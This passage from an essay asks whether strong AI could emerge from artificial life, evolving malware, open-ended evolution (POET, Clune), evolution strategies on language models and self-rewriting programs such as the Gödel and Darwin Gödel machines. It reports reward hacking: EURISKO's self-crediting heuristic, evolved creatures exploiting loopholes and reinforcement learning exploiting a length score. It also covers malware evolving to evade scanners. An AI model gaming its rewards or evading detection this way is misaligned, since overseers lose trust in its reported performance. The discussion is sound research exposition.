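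Whole programs have also merged. A worm is an executable file, so a virus that infects executable files may infect a worm, which then carries the virus to other computers. Botezatu (2012), in *Virus infects worm by mistake*, reports that the security company Bitdefender found 40,000 such hybrids in a sample of 10 million files, or 0.4%. The number of separate accidents is unclear, since a single hybrid can make thousands of copies. Botezatu expected hybrids to do more damage than their creators intended, but *Bitdefender researchers find evidence of viruses infecting worms* (2012) notes that the company offered no evidence that a hybrid does more harm than a separate virus and worm on the same machine.

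These cases resemble the mergers that Agüera y Arcas considers the main source of complexity in evolution. But the worm and the virus each kept doing what it was written to do. Such accidents helped the programs because scanners had more trouble recognising the changed program, or because a virus reached machines it could not have reached alone.

### The case for evolving malware

Iliopoulos and colleagues go further, arguing from these accidents that computer viruses, which already copy themselves and face selection, lack only useful variation. Changing single bits would almost never provide it, but exchanging whole working pieces of code, as the macro viruses did, is much more likely to leave a program that runs. If malware could vary in this way, they would expect it to develop complex new behaviour, provided its surroundings offered opportunities to exploit.

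They don't think time would be a problem either. In a laboratory experiment, one strain of *E. coli* bacteria evolved the ability to feed on a new substance, citrate, after about 31,500 generations. A virus that copied itself once a minute would reach that number in about three weeks.

In support, they cite the evolution of EQU in Avida, but that happened only when the researchers also rewarded simpler functions. Short generations would let malware try more variants, but they would not supply a series of rewarded steps towards a distant ability. Iliopoulos and colleagues also acknowledge that self-evolving malware had yet to appear, apart from some failed attempts, and that evolution might mostly make a threat harmless, as often happens in biology. Their argument makes it plausible that malware could evolve new ways to survive, which is a serious security concern, but it gives no reason to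 expect general intelligence. (If a language model wrote the changes, this would be guided evolution.)

### What antivirus software selects for

A scanner that searches for known signatures removes viruses that look familiar, which favours unfamiliar ones. One that monitors behaviour favours viruses that act like ordinary software. Iliopoulos and colleagues expect the pressure to imitate ordinary software to be strong, because antivirus companies try hard to avoid false alarms about legitimate programs.

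A computer virus can resemble a legitimate program without understanding it. Some biological viruses evolved proteins that mimic parts of the immune system without anything like thought, because the particles with a closer resemblance left more copies. Any computer virus that happened to acquire the right disguise would also leave more copies.

In principle, a virus that could predict what defenders would do next would last longer, so an arms race might favor reasoning. However, each step toward that ability would have to help the virus survive or spread, and half of a reasoning system is useless to a program that needs only to copy itself and go unnoticed for a few days. In *Malware "Ecology" Viewed as Ecological Succession*, Smith (2014) compared 25 years of malware history to the way one plant community replaces another after a disturbance. Changes in the computing environment, competition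 between malicious programs and improvements in antivirus software led to new types of malware that spread in different ways, but none of this required malware to become better at solving problems in general.

Biological viruses have been under the same kind of selection as computer viruses, but for longer. They mutate readily, exist in enormous numbers and have to survive attacks from immune systems. They have become very good at infecting cells, but none has evolved anything like a brain. This is strong evidence that selection for spreading and hiding does not reward general cognition, however much useful variation there is.

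### The minimum-size argument

A commenter on Isaac Lewis's *Thoughts On The Relationship Between Life and Intelligence* (2013) thought that the minimum size of an intelligence alone ruled out intelligent computer viruses. Nobody knows this minimum, but the human genome is a rough comparison. It has about 3 billion base pairs at 2 bits each, or about 750 megabytes. A 4,000-byte virus is about 190,000 times smaller, and a 200-byte virus is nearly 4 million times smaller.

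A program for intelligence could be shorter than the genome, which also contains instructions for the rest of the body and may include much that does nothing. If only 1% of the genome were needed to build a brain that can learn, 7.5 megabytes might be enough, though this is still nearly 1,900 times the size of the larger virus. The comparison can also make the task look too easy, because people acquire most of their knowledge after birth. A program as short as the genome would still need a great deal of memory and experience to become intelligent.

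One reply is that programs can grow. Ackley notes that over about sixty years they went from a few bytes to hundreds of megabytes. A 4,000-byte program would match the genome after doubling in size only 17 to 18 times, and accidental duplication could provide some of the material. In nature, a second copy of a gene can change while the first keeps working. Similarly, Ackley found two identical copies of a block of code in the image editor GIMP, and he thought such duplication made software easier to evolve. But GIMP grew because people wanted more features and wrote them.

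Spafford pointed out that larger viruses are easier to notice, so a virus that grows by accident is more likely to be detected. He also thought that a virus programmed to evolve would probably be larger than the operating system of the computer it infected, and he doubted that it could run on enough machines to evolve.

That doubt made more sense in 1994 than it does today. A 750-megabyte program would have filled about 520 of the floppy disks that carried viruses then, but a 100-megabit connection can now transfer it in a minute. It would still be at a disadvantage to smaller viruses. A 4,000-byte virus takes about a third of a millisecond on the same connection, so it could spread to many machines before the larger program finished its first transfer. The extra code would have to bring an advantage large enough to make up for this at each stage of growth. Tierra's programs became shorter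 under a similar penalty for length.

The size argument therefore doesn't rule out intelligent viruses by itself, since computers and networks are large enough for a program as long as the genome. The stronger objection is that nothing in a virus's environment favors growth towards intelligence.

### Are viruses alive?

Lewis claimed in an essay that computer viruses are alive because they reproduce and resist deletion. Farmer and Belin listed properties associated with life, such as self-reproduction, a stored self-description, and a metabolism. They thought computer viruses had most of these properties, but possibly not stability under small changes or the ability to evolve.

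Spafford went through nearly the same list and was more skeptical. He argued that a virus doesn't strictly copy itself, because the computer does the copying. Similarly, someone could build a photocopier from its blueprints and use it to copy them, but this would not make the blueprints alive. He also denied that viruses have a metabolism, since a computer typically uses the same energy whether it runs a virus or a game. In his view, programmers are the only source of change in viruses, and nobody could make viruses alive without drastically changing the definition of life.

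Ackley asked whether anyone really wanted to argue that the Melissa virus was not artificial life. He noted that biological viruses also depend on their hosts' machinery, and that the inside of a cell is as hospitable to them as a computer is to its viruses. He also treated whole computer networks as living systems. In his view, human involvement doesn't necessarily make the process less evolutionary, because nobody is in charge of a large enough system and market forces act as a kind of selection.

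In *Similarities and Dissimilarities of Computer Viruses and Biological Viruses*, Korthof (2006) distinguishes units of life from units of evolution, which this debate tends to combine. The two groups only partly overlap. A mule is alive but leaves no descendants, and Korthof counts viruses among the things that evolve without being alive. Only the ability to evolve matters for the question of strong AI, since bacteria are alive without being intelligent.

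Spafford and Ackley agree that people write the changes to viruses but disagree about whether to call the result evolution. A book review on the website Was Darwin Wrong? observes that viruses and virus scanners evolve together, but also that people design viruses with full knowledge of the operating systems they attack. This process could produce very capable programs, but because people guide it, it provides little evidence about what software would do unattended.

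Farmer and Belin made the most optimistic forecast. They expected artificial organisms to appear within 50 to 100 years of 1990, and thought someone would probably create a virus with "a robust capacity to evolve" that would progress far beyond its original form. But they expected people to design these organisms at first and to keep partial control of their reproduction. Even if they were right, strong AI would not come from an ordinary virus that mutated by chance.

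### Could the Internet wake up?

A post in Scientific American asked whether strong AI might emerge from the Internet as a whole rather than from any single program. Its author admitted that this sounds like putting spare parts in a box and hoping for a bicycle, but he thought the Internet might be different because it isn't a random heap of parts. It had about 15 billion active connections at the time, many of its programs search for patterns in data, and people constantly use and adjust it.

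These facts show that the Internet is complex, but they don't identify a process that would make it intelligent. A brain's intelligence depends on more than the number of its connections. Evolution shaped the brain's structure over hundreds of millions of years, and learning adjusts its connections throughout life. The Internet would need some process with a comparable effect.

Natural selection can't act on the Internet as a whole, because there is only one Internet and it doesn't reproduce. Selection could act on programs within the Internet, but the ones that copy themselves unattended are viruses and worms, which have the limitations described above. People also copy and modify useful software, and Ackley compares the sharing of open-source code to the way bacteria exchange genes. That process produces better programs, but programmers supply the new ideas.

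The post also suggested that an AI could emerge, evolve and swamp the Internet in fractions of a second. A signal in optical fibre takes about a tenth of a second to travel halfway around the world, so any process that relies on exchanges between distant computers could complete only a few rounds in that time, far fewer than the thousands of generations evolution usually needs.

Machine learning, which the post also mentions, is a more plausible candidate. Many systems on the Internet adjust themselves to achieve some goal, such as predicting which advertisement a person will click on. Usually a narrow goal produces a narrow skill, but learning to predict the next word of a text gave language models a wide range of abilities that nobody had programmed individually. A company that trained a very large system for some commercial purpose might likewise find that the system could reason about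 almost anything. This would count as unintended emergence, and it is much more likely than an intelligent virus. However, it would require enormous computation, varied data, and a goal that general reasoning helps to achieve. The intelligence would come from a training process that people had deliberately built and paid for, and self-copying programs would not be needed.

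## Evolution aimed at intelligence: evolved creatures, neural networks and tasks

Deliberate evolution is the most promising route from artificial life to strong AI. It avoids the main obstacles that computer viruses face, because an experimenter can reward reasoning and build programs from parts that tolerate mutation.

### Evolved bodies and brains

In 1994 the computer-graphics researcher Karl Sims evolved creatures made of rigid blocks in a simulated physical world. Each gene specified a block, its joint and a small circuit to control its movement, and links between genes determined how the blocks fitted together. One new link could therefore add a second flipper and the circuit that made it paddle, and mutations of this kind often leave a creature that works.

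A typical population had 300 creatures. The computer built each one from its genes, simulated it for about ten seconds and scored it, for example on how fast it swam. The best fifth survived, and their mutated or combined offspring replaced the rest. A hundred generations took about three hours on a parallel computer with 32 processors.

Selection for swimming produced paddlers, tail-waggers and long creatures that moved like water snakes. Selection for speed on land produced hoppers and creatures that crawled like inchworms. Others evolved to follow a light or, as Sims shows in *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, to compete for control of a green cube. Some creatures scored well through unexpected loopholes. For example, a tall creature could score well for speed on land by falling over, so Sims let every creature collapse before its test began.

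Nobody designed these bodies or movements, and some would have been hard to design by hand. But many single-celled algae can swim towards a light.

Arend Hintze, an AI researcher, similarly evolves brains for digital creatures. His method, neuroevolution, uses mutation and selection to shape a neural network, a web of simple units whose connections have adjustable strengths called weights. In *What an Artificial Intelligence Researcher Fears about AI*, an essay reprinted in Scientific American, he writes that his creatures can do simple navigation tasks, make simple decisions and remember a couple of bits. He expects to evolve machines with much better general intelligence soon, and ultimately hopes to reach the human level.

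His plan is to set increasingly complex tasks and copy the creatures that do best. However, he doesn't explain which tasks would lead from two bits of memory to a mind that can learn law or chemistry. His forecast is also loose, placing superintelligence 50 to 250 years away.

### Why not select for intelligence directly?

*AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) gives two reasons why the obvious approach, giving every program an intelligence test and copying the highest scorers, is likely to fail. The first is that most programs would score zero. Clune borrows an example from Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, who imagine trying to breed human intelligence from bacteria by giving them IQ tests. The test cannot distinguish promising candidates from hopeless ones until something has roughly the intelligence of a child.

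The second is that a score can reward the wrong changes. Microwave ovens came from radar research, which had nothing to do with cooking. Someone who scored devices on how fast they heated food, and funded only those a little faster than the last one, would have rejected that research and got better stoves instead.

Lehman and Stanley tried removing the goal. Their "novelty search" copies programs that behave differently from earlier ones, and it solved some problems where selecting for the goal got stuck. But novelty alone doesn't make a program good at anything, so later methods, called quality-diversity algorithms, keep the best performer in each category, such as the fastest tall robot and the fastest short one. A variant bred for one category can also replace the best performer in another if it does better there.

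All these methods still work in a fixed world that a person has built, so programs have nothing left to gain once they have mastered it, as in Avida.

### POET: evolving the tasks as well

In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) let the tasks evolve too. Each task is an obstacle course for a simulated two-legged walker, with gaps, stumps and rough ground. Each course has its own agent, a small neural network with about 2,800 weights that senses the terrain and moves the walker's hips and knees. The agent gains points for moving forward and loses 100 for falling. A course counts as solved when its agent reaches the end with at least 230 points.

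POET starts with flat ground and an untrained agent, then repeats three operations:

1. It creates new courses. When an agent scores at least 200, POET can copy its course with random changes, such as a wider gap. It keeps new courses only if a current agent scores between 50 and 300 on them, which excludes the hopeless and the trivial, and it favours those least like earlier courses. Up to 20 are active at once, and the oldest make way for new ones.
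2. It improves each agent on its own course. The computer tries 512 randomly altered versions of the agent and shifts its weights towards the changes that scored well. This method is called an evolution strategy.
3. It tries transfers. POET periodically tests agents on each other's courses, and if a visitor does better than the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over.

One transfer shows why the third operation helps. An early agent learned to cross flat ground in a crouch, which worked well enough that it never learned to stand. POET then created a course with small stumps, where a copy of the agent kept tripping and eventually learned to stand and jump. POET moved this copy back to flat ground, where it walked upright and, with further training, scored 349. The original agent reached only 309 after the same amount of further training.

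Wang and colleagues then tested whether a new agent could learn a hard course by training only on that course. They used five courses that POET had created and solved, with five attempts per course and up to 16,000 improvement steps per attempt. The best score on any course was 39.6. Most agents learned to walk up to the first serious obstacle and stop, because standing still avoided the penalty for falling.

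The agent did better when it started on flat ground and the course became harder in steps until it matched the target. This approach often succeeded on the easiest group of targets but failed on the harder ones. Without transfers, POET itself solved no course in the hardest group.

The comparison favours POET in two ways. First, Wang and colleagues chose the target courses from those POET had already solved, so the test doesn't show that POET could solve a course someone else had picked. They acknowledge that POET can't guarantee reaching any particular target. Second, the gradual method got only as many training steps as POET had used on the winning agent's own line of descent. POET was also training agents on up to 19 other courses at the same time, and transfers let it benefit from that work.

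Even so, the experiment supports an important part of the case for evolution. Training on other tasks first can produce abilities that training directly on the target task does not, and an algorithm can find useful intermediate tasks by itself. Each run took about ten days on 256 processor cores and produced a good walker.

### Clune's AI-generating algorithms

Jeff Clune, who helped to lead the POET work at Uber, proposed extending the idea all the way to general intelligence. He contrasts two approaches. In the "manual" one, researchers discover the components of intelligence one at a time, such as memory and attention, and somebody eventually combines dozens of them into a working machine. In the other, people build an "AI-generating algorithm" that learns as much of the design as possible. Clune divides the second approach into three parts:

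- The first part searches for the network's architecture, meaning how its units connect. By 2019 automatic searches had already found networks that beat human designs on standard image-recognition tests.
- The second part learns the learning method itself. An outer process adjusts a network over many tasks until it becomes quick at learning new ones, much as evolution produced brains that learn during an animal's life.
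- The third part generates the tasks and worlds in which agents learn. Clune considers this the hardest and least understood, and describes POET as a first step.

Clune gives two main arguments for this approach. First, he expects learned designs to replace human ones in AI research, as they did in computer vision. Researchers spent decades designing ways for computers to detect edges and textures in images, but from about 2012, networks that learned the whole process from data did better. Second, he argues that evolution has already produced general intelligence, which makes it "the only approach that we are certain can work".

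That certainty applies only to evolution on nature's scale, and Clune presents the task as finding a version that needs far less computation. The existence of humans doesn't show that such a version is possible. His proposed AI-generating algorithm could also succeed without evolution, because other methods can run the outer process, including ones that use calculus to improve a network.

Clune thought his approach was more likely than the manual one to reach general AI first, though he was very uncertain. The large language models that have since made the most progress don't fit either approach well. People designed their architecture, but the models learned nearly everything else from human writing. This supports his view that learning works better than hand-design. It also shows that a system can acquire broad abilities without inventing its own tasks, at least when people have written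 down so much of what they know.

### Novel and learnable

POET's creators wanted a process that would never run out of new challenges, an open-endedness that Tierra and Avida lacked. In *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023) found the term applied to machine intelligence as early as 1969, when a writer named Reader argued that a machine could keep imitating the human intellect only if it never stopped learning. Under their own minimal definition, a process is open-ended if it never stops producing, from time to time, something an observer considers new.

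Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, make this more precise and add a second requirement. Suppose an observer watches a system produce a series of things, such as aircraft designs, and tries to predict later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting item T after seeing the first t items. The system is open-ended for that observer if its output is both:

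- novel: for every t and every later T, there is a still later item T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T);
- learnable: whenever t < t′ < T, ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T).

The first test is that something more surprising is always still to come. The second is that studying what has already appeared makes each future item less surprising. Random static on a television fails the first test, because once the observer has learned what static is like, later static is no harder to predict. A television that someone keeps switching to unrelated channels fails the second, because earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

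The answer depends on the observer. A mouse couldn't learn anything from a series of new aircraft designs, and an alien expert might find none of them new. For an engineering student, they could be both novel and learnable. The observer also decides which features to predict, so the definition still requires choosing what counts as interesting.

By this standard, Hughes and colleagues consider AlphaGo open-ended but narrow. During training it kept finding strategies that surprised expert players, who could then learn from them, but they applied only to Go. Language models are general, but one trained on a fixed collection of text can't keep surprising an observer who has learned to predict that text.

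Hughes and colleagues' case for open-endedness starts from the definition of superhuman AI as a system that outperforms every human at a wide range of tasks. Such a system would have to go beyond what people already know. A fixed collection of human writing is a poor basis for that, partly because people record their discoveries much more often than how they made them. Hughes and colleagues conclude that the system would need to propose ideas, test them and build on the results, as scientists do.

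Hughes and colleagues' conclusion is plausible, but the word "essential" in their title is too strong if the observer is human. They point out that a superhuman AI might make discoveries nobody could follow, so its output would fail the learnability test for people. The AI would be no less capable for that. The argument also concerns only superhuman AI. A machine that matched people at nearly all mental work would be strong AI even if it never discovered anything new.

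The argument also does not require evolution, which is only one of four methods they suggest for making language models open-ended. They expected progress from training ever larger models on fixed data to level off soon. That prediction is hard to check separately, because developers now also use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts.

### Many specialists, and worlds that people supply

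One objection to POET as a path to general intelligence is that each agent specializes in its own course. Hughes and colleagues describe the result as a diverse population of highly capable specialists. The problem might get worse in richer worlds. Clune imagines a single run producing water worlds, deserts and mountains, each with agents suited to that world alone. The process doesn't reward an agent for being able to manage in all of them.

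He replies that only one lineage has to succeed. On Earth, evolution produced millions of species adapted to particular ways of life, and one of them became generally intelligent. This shows that specialisation in other species doesn't prevent generality in one, but a process with one success in millions could require a great deal of computation. Wang and colleagues suggest more direct remedies, such as scoring each agent on several courses at once, or using POET's courses to train networks that learn how to learn.

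AdA, a system from DeepMind, shows that training on varied tasks can produce a more general agent. DeepMind trained a single agent in a simulated three-dimensional world with 25 billion possible tasks, and a program chose the tasks from which the agent could learn most. The agent learned to solve many kinds of task it had never seen, sometimes at the first attempt. It used reinforcement learning, not evolution, but the selection of tasks served much the same purpose as in POET.

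AdA also illustrates the other main objection, that people still have to supply the space of possible tasks. Its new abilities began to level off after about a month of training, which Hughes and colleagues attribute to the limits of both the tasks and the network. POET has a firmer limit, because its designers set a maximum gap width and stump height. However long it runs, it cannot produce other kinds of task, such as opening a door, solving a chess problem or using algebra. *Enhanced POET* (2020), a follow-up, acknowledges that the original still had trouble balancing creativity with optimisation.

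Clune proposes having a neural network generate the worlds. In principle, a suitable network could describe any environment that a computer can run, a property he calls "Darwin Complete". In an early test, a generating network produced artificial training images for a second network, which learned to recognise handwritten digits four times faster than from real examples. That test had a fixed goal, but for an open-ended version, somebody has to specify which new worlds are worth keeping, and Clune writes that he has only tentative ideas about how to do this. He also worries that a system able to generate every possible world might have too many useless ones to search through.

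Hughes and colleagues propose using language models to choose the tasks. A model trained on human writing has learned a lot about what people find interesting, so it could suggest tasks and filter out pointless ones. This may well work better than mutating worlds at random. It would also make evolution guided rather than blind, since the model's choices would reflect human judgement.

### One score or a derivative for every weight

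While some researchers worked on better tasks for evolution, most of the progress in AI came from gradient descent, which gets much more information from each trial. An evolutionary trial returns one number, the score. Gradient descent uses backpropagation, which works backwards from the network's error to calculate a derivative for every weight, which is how much the error would change if that weight changed slightly.

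A network with two weights, a and b, is enough to show the difference. It receives the inputs 2 and 3 and predicts 2a + 3b. Both weights start at 1, so it predicts 5. If the right answer is 10, the squared error is (5 − 10)² = 25.

Backpropagation gives a derivative of 2 × (5 − 10) × 2 = −20 for a and 2 × (5 − 10) × 3 = −30 for b. Raising either weight will reduce the error, and raising b will reduce it faster. Subtracting 0.01 times its derivative from each weight gives a = 1.2 and b = 1.3. The network then predicts 6.3, and the error falls to 13.69.

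An evolution strategy doesn't know the formula. It changes both weights at once and looks at the result:

| Change to a | Change to b | Prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | +0.1 | 5.5 | 20.25 |
| +0.1 | −0.1 | 4.9 | 26.01 |
| −0.1 | +0.1 | 5.1 | 24.01 |
| −0.1 | −0.1 | 4.5 | 30.25 |

No single row reveals which weight is responsible for the error. To find out, the strategy adds the errors from trials that raised a, subtracts those from trials that lowered it, and divides by the number of trials times the size of the change:

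(20.25 + 26.01 − 24.01 − 30.25) ÷ (4 × 0.1) = −20.

The same calculation for b gives −30. Four trials have recovered what backpropagation found in one pass.

The match is exact here because the four trials cover every combination of up and down. A real evolution strategy uses random changes, so its estimate contains noise, and the noise grows with the number of weights. For small changes, the cosine of the angle between the estimated direction and the best one is roughly

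√(n ÷ (n + d)),

where n is the number of trials and d is the number of weights. A value of 1 means that the directions agree perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated. POET used 512 trials for about 2,800 weights, which gives 0.39. With 30 trials and 7 billion weights, the result is about 0.00007. The cost of backpropagation, by contrast, is only a few times that of running the network once, however many weights it has.

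Training on text increased gradient descent's advantage over evolution. A language model makes hundreds of next-word predictions on one page of writing, and the error in each provides a derivative for every weight. An evolutionary trial on the same page would reduce all those errors to one score.

Backpropagation needs an unbroken chain of derivatives from the error back to the weights, and some problems don't have one. A program either passes a test or fails it, and a creature has a whole number of leg joints. Evolution can still work on such problems because it needs only a score. Reinforcement learning partly gets around the difficulty by making the choices that led to a good outcome more likely, but it can be hard to tell which of many choices contributed to that outcome.

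### Evolution strategies for language models

The calculation for 7 billion weights suggests that evolution strategies should be hopeless for language models, and until recently most researchers assumed they were. Earlier versions used populations of 10,000 or more on networks with at most a few million weights. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) tried the method with a population of only 30 on models with up to 8 billion weights.

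Each round has four steps:

1. The computer makes 30 versions of the model by adding a little random noise to every weight.
2. It scores each version on the task.
3. It compares each score with the average for the round.
4. It shifts the original model towards the noise that scored above average and away from the noise that scored below.

Storing billions of random numbers for every version would take too much memory, so the computer stores only the seed that generated them and recreates them from it when needed.

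The task was Countdown, in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved before further training, after the best of three versions of reinforcement learning, and after evolution.

| Model | Before | Best reinforcement learning | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
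| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.7 | 14.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 10.0 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 3.2 | 39.4 | 51.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

Evolution outperformed reinforcement learning on all seven models, even though Qiu and colleagues used the same evolution settings for every model and tuned reinforcement learning separately for each. In another experiment, which rewarded short answers, reinforcement learning tended to exploit the score unless the researchers added a penalty, while evolution did not exploit it even without one. They think this is because evolution improves a group of models with similar weights, so a trick that works only for one exact set of weights gains little.

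This surprising result doesn't mean that evolution can replace the training that made these models. They had all learned language and some arithmetic by gradient descent, then been trained further to follow instructions. Even the smallest model, which solved almost no Countdown problems at first, could read the question and write an expression. A network with random weights would have no such abilities to build on. The models' earlier training may also explain how 30 trials can be enough. If most small random changes to a trained model hardly affect its performance, the noise in each step does little harm, and the small useful part can add up over many rounds. Countdown is a single kind of arithmetic puzzle, so the scores don't show whether the models became more capable in general.

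Language models can also supply the mutations when programs evolve. Hughes and colleagues describe FunSearch, which evolved programs that produced new results in pure mathematics, and Eureka, which evolved the scoring rules used to teach robots complex movements. Both worked in areas where a computer could check the results. As of 2024, Hughes and colleagues considered extending the method to programs in general an open problem. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent, applies the method to its own code.

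## Programs that rewrite themselves: from the Gödel machine to language-model agents

A program can change its own code in different ways. A digital organism in Avida changes at random, through copying errors, while a polymorphic virus follows a fixed rule that its author wrote. In principle, a program could also study its own design, work out what limits it and write something better, as a human programmer would. Most hopes for self-improving AI rest on this kind of redesign, because it doesn't depend on random changes that happen to help.

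In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) classifies programs that rewrite themselves by what their changes achieve. Viruses that disguise themselves modify their code but keep the same underlying algorithm. Self-improving programs get better at their task, usually by tuning, but the gains soon shrink. Recursively self-improving programs would also get better at improving themselves, so the gains could continue or even grow.

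Yampolskiy's example of shrinking gains is a supercompiler, a program that rewrites programs, including itself, to run faster. In his illustration, the first self-rewrite raises its efficiency by perhaps 20% and the second by 3%, and after a few more rounds the gains stop. The supercompiler is now faster, but its method of optimising programs is no better. As of 2015, Yampolskiy knew of no working program that improved itself recursively.

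### EURISKO and the bootstrap fallacy

The best-known early attempts came from the computer scientist Douglas Lenat. In the 1970s he wrote AM, which started with simple concepts from set theory and a few hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb, for combining concepts and judging which results were interesting. AM arrived at ideas such as prime numbers, but it could not change its heuristics, and it eventually found little that was new. Lenat's next program, EURISKO, could also create and alter heuristics. In 1981, with Lenat guiding the search, it designed a fleet that won a national tournament of the war game Traveller. It also failed in strange ways, as when one heuristic earned a high rating by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another heuristic found something valuable.

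EURISKO also stopped producing new ideas. In 1983 Lenat and John Seely Brown explained that AM had owed much of its success to the programming language Lisp. A mathematical concept took only a few lines of Lisp, and a small change to those lines often produced another meaningful concept. Heuristics took much more code, and small changes to them rarely produced anything useful. AM's concepts therefore met the second of the five conditions for blind evolution, variation that does not destroy function, better than heuristics did.

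Adding concepts also made the search harder. Each new concept can be combined with all the others, so 100 concepts form 4,950 pairs and 1,000 form about 500,000. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, attributes the failure of AM and EURISKO to such a limit and finds the same limit in genetic programming.

Such failures led many researchers to call the idea of a machine that improves itself without limit the "bootstrap fallacy". Hall sets out the arguments on both sides. By 2007 every attempt in half a century had stalled. Programs that learned from experience could learn only within an area defined in advance, while programs with more general abilities got them from programmers. Animals have limits too, since chimpanzees learn a great deal but will never build a machine as intelligent as themselves. There is also a theoretical reason to expect limits. A learner needs built-in assumptions about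 what to look for, but strong assumptions restrict it to the problems they fit, and weak ones leave too many possibilities to search.

Hall answers that evolution faced the same growing search and, by that reasoning, should have stalled at single-celled life. Since it didn't, he infers that there must be some way to keep the search manageable as complexity increases. Nobody has yet reproduced this in software, as the plateaus in Tierra and Avida show. Hall finds the example of science more convincing. Individual scientists get stuck in their assumptions, but others try different ones, and he sees no upper bound on what the community can learn. A machine with human-level intelligence could be copied to form such a community, so he concludes that unlimited self-improvement is possible.

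Hall's conclusion doesn't help much with reaching strong AI. He expected unlimited self-improvement to begin only with a community of machines that were each as capable as a research scientist, and those machines would already be strong AI. But the people who allege a fallacy also demand more than strong AI requires. A program might reach the human level before its self-improvement stopped for good.

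Hall also predicted that the first human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers, because automatic programming was one of the least developed parts of AI. But language models became useful programmers early. So, contrary to what Hall expected, a system can work on its own code well before it has general intelligence.

### Are there limits in principle?

Yampolskiy collected many arguments against recursive self-improvement. Some rest on real limits that don't imply a ceiling below human intelligence. For example, physics limits how much computing a given amount of matter can do, and a program that already plays checkers perfectly can't get better at it.

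One argument, which Yampolskiy credits to Mahoney, gives a numerical limit. Suppose a program P₁ writes P₂, which writes P₃, and so on, with no input from outside. Anyone who has P₁ can reconstruct the nth program by running the chain and counting to n. The nth program therefore contains at most about

log₂(n)

more bits of information than the first. After a million generations, the whole chain has gained about 20 bits. Yampolskiy infers that such a system could gain very little knowledge in practice.

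This limit applies only to a program cut off from the world. A program gets new information when it reads, runs experiments or receives test results. Information in this sense also differs from ability. A very short program could play perfect chess by checking every possible game, but no computer could finish running it. Replacing it with one that plays well in a few seconds would be an enormous improvement, even if it added little information.

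Yampolskiy also sketches a proof that self-improvement is impossible. Suppose a program can't solve a certain problem. If it rewrites itself and then solves the problem, the rewriting was part of its solution, so it could solve the problem all along, which is a contradiction. But this works only if "can solve" includes what any later version of the program could solve, which is broader than the usual meaning.

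His practical objections are stronger. A change that makes a program better at chess may make it worse at poker, so it is often unclear whether a new version is an improvement. Small errors that do no immediate harm are hard to detect and could build up over many generations. A program might also be too complex to understand itself, just as a squirrel can't understand how a squirrel's brain works, and each improvement could make the next harder by adding complexity. Nobody knows whether this complexity would stop a self-improving program. People often improve things they don't fully understand by trying changes and keeping the ones that work, but this requires a reliable test.

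### The Gödel machine: prove first, then rewrite

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, proposed a program that would never have to guess whether a change was an improvement. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who had constructed mathematical statements that refer to themselves. A Gödel machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program, a second program that searches for proofs, and a set of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the machine's own initial code, what its designers know about the environment, and the utility function, which specifies what the machine should maximise. A typical utility function is the expected total of all future rewards:

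u = E[r(now) + … + r(T)],

where r is the reward at each step, T is the end of the machine's lifetime, and E means the average over the possible futures, weighted by their probability. The machine then works as follows:

1. The problem solver deals with the environment, while the proof searcher generates possible rewrites of the machine's code and tries to prove theorems about them.
2. The proof searcher looks for a proof that making a particular rewrite now gives higher expected utility than leaving the code as it is.
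3. If it finds one, the machine makes the rewrite at once. The rewrite can replace any of the software, including the proof searcher. It can even replace the utility function, but only if the new one is provably better by the standard of the old one.

If the machine leaves its code unchanged, it can keep searching and might find a better rewrite later. A successful proof must therefore also show that waiting isn't worthwhile. This is why Schmidhuber calls the rewrites globally optimal, though only relative to the axioms and what the machine can prove.

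Schmidhuber thinks that small changes will often be easier to prove useful than large ones. Suppose a machine's goals include avoiding hunger, the fridge is empty at 8:00 pm, and the shops close at 8:30. The machine has no time to work out the best route, but it may be able to prove that leaving now is better than staying at home.

Useful proofs are hard to obtain. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so even a machine with unlimited computing power would miss some real improvements because it couldn't prove they were improvements. Löb's theorem implies that such a system can't prove its own reasoning sound unless it is inconsistent, which makes it hard for a program to verify that a successor will reason correctly.

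The axioms are a more immediate problem, because a proof about the real world needs axioms that describe the relevant part of it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, consider giving an AI coding system a tool for running tests. The tool may help, or it may confuse the system if it was designed for a different setup. Proving that it would help requires axioms that predict how a language model will respond to it, and nobody has such axioms.

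The search could also take impractically long. Schmidhuber's initial proof searcher tries short programs that generate proofs, called proof techniques, and gives longer ones a smaller share of the time. If there are ten possible instructions, a technique of 30 instructions gets a share of 10^-30, so finding a proof with it can take about 10^30 times as long as running the technique alone. Schmidhuber calls the search's order of complexity optimal, which means only that this factor does not grow as the problems get harder. A Gödel machine could replace its proof searcher with a faster one, but it would first have to use the slow one to find a proof that justifies the change.

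Schmidhuber replies that people can't do much either when no proof exists that a rewrite is useful. This is wrong about engineering, where programmers rarely prove that a change will help before they make it. They test it and accept that they will sometimes be mistaken.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces proof with testing. Each of its coding agents combines a language model with a program that gives the model instructions and tools and carries out its commands. The system rewrites that program but not the model. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing, creating or overwriting whole files.

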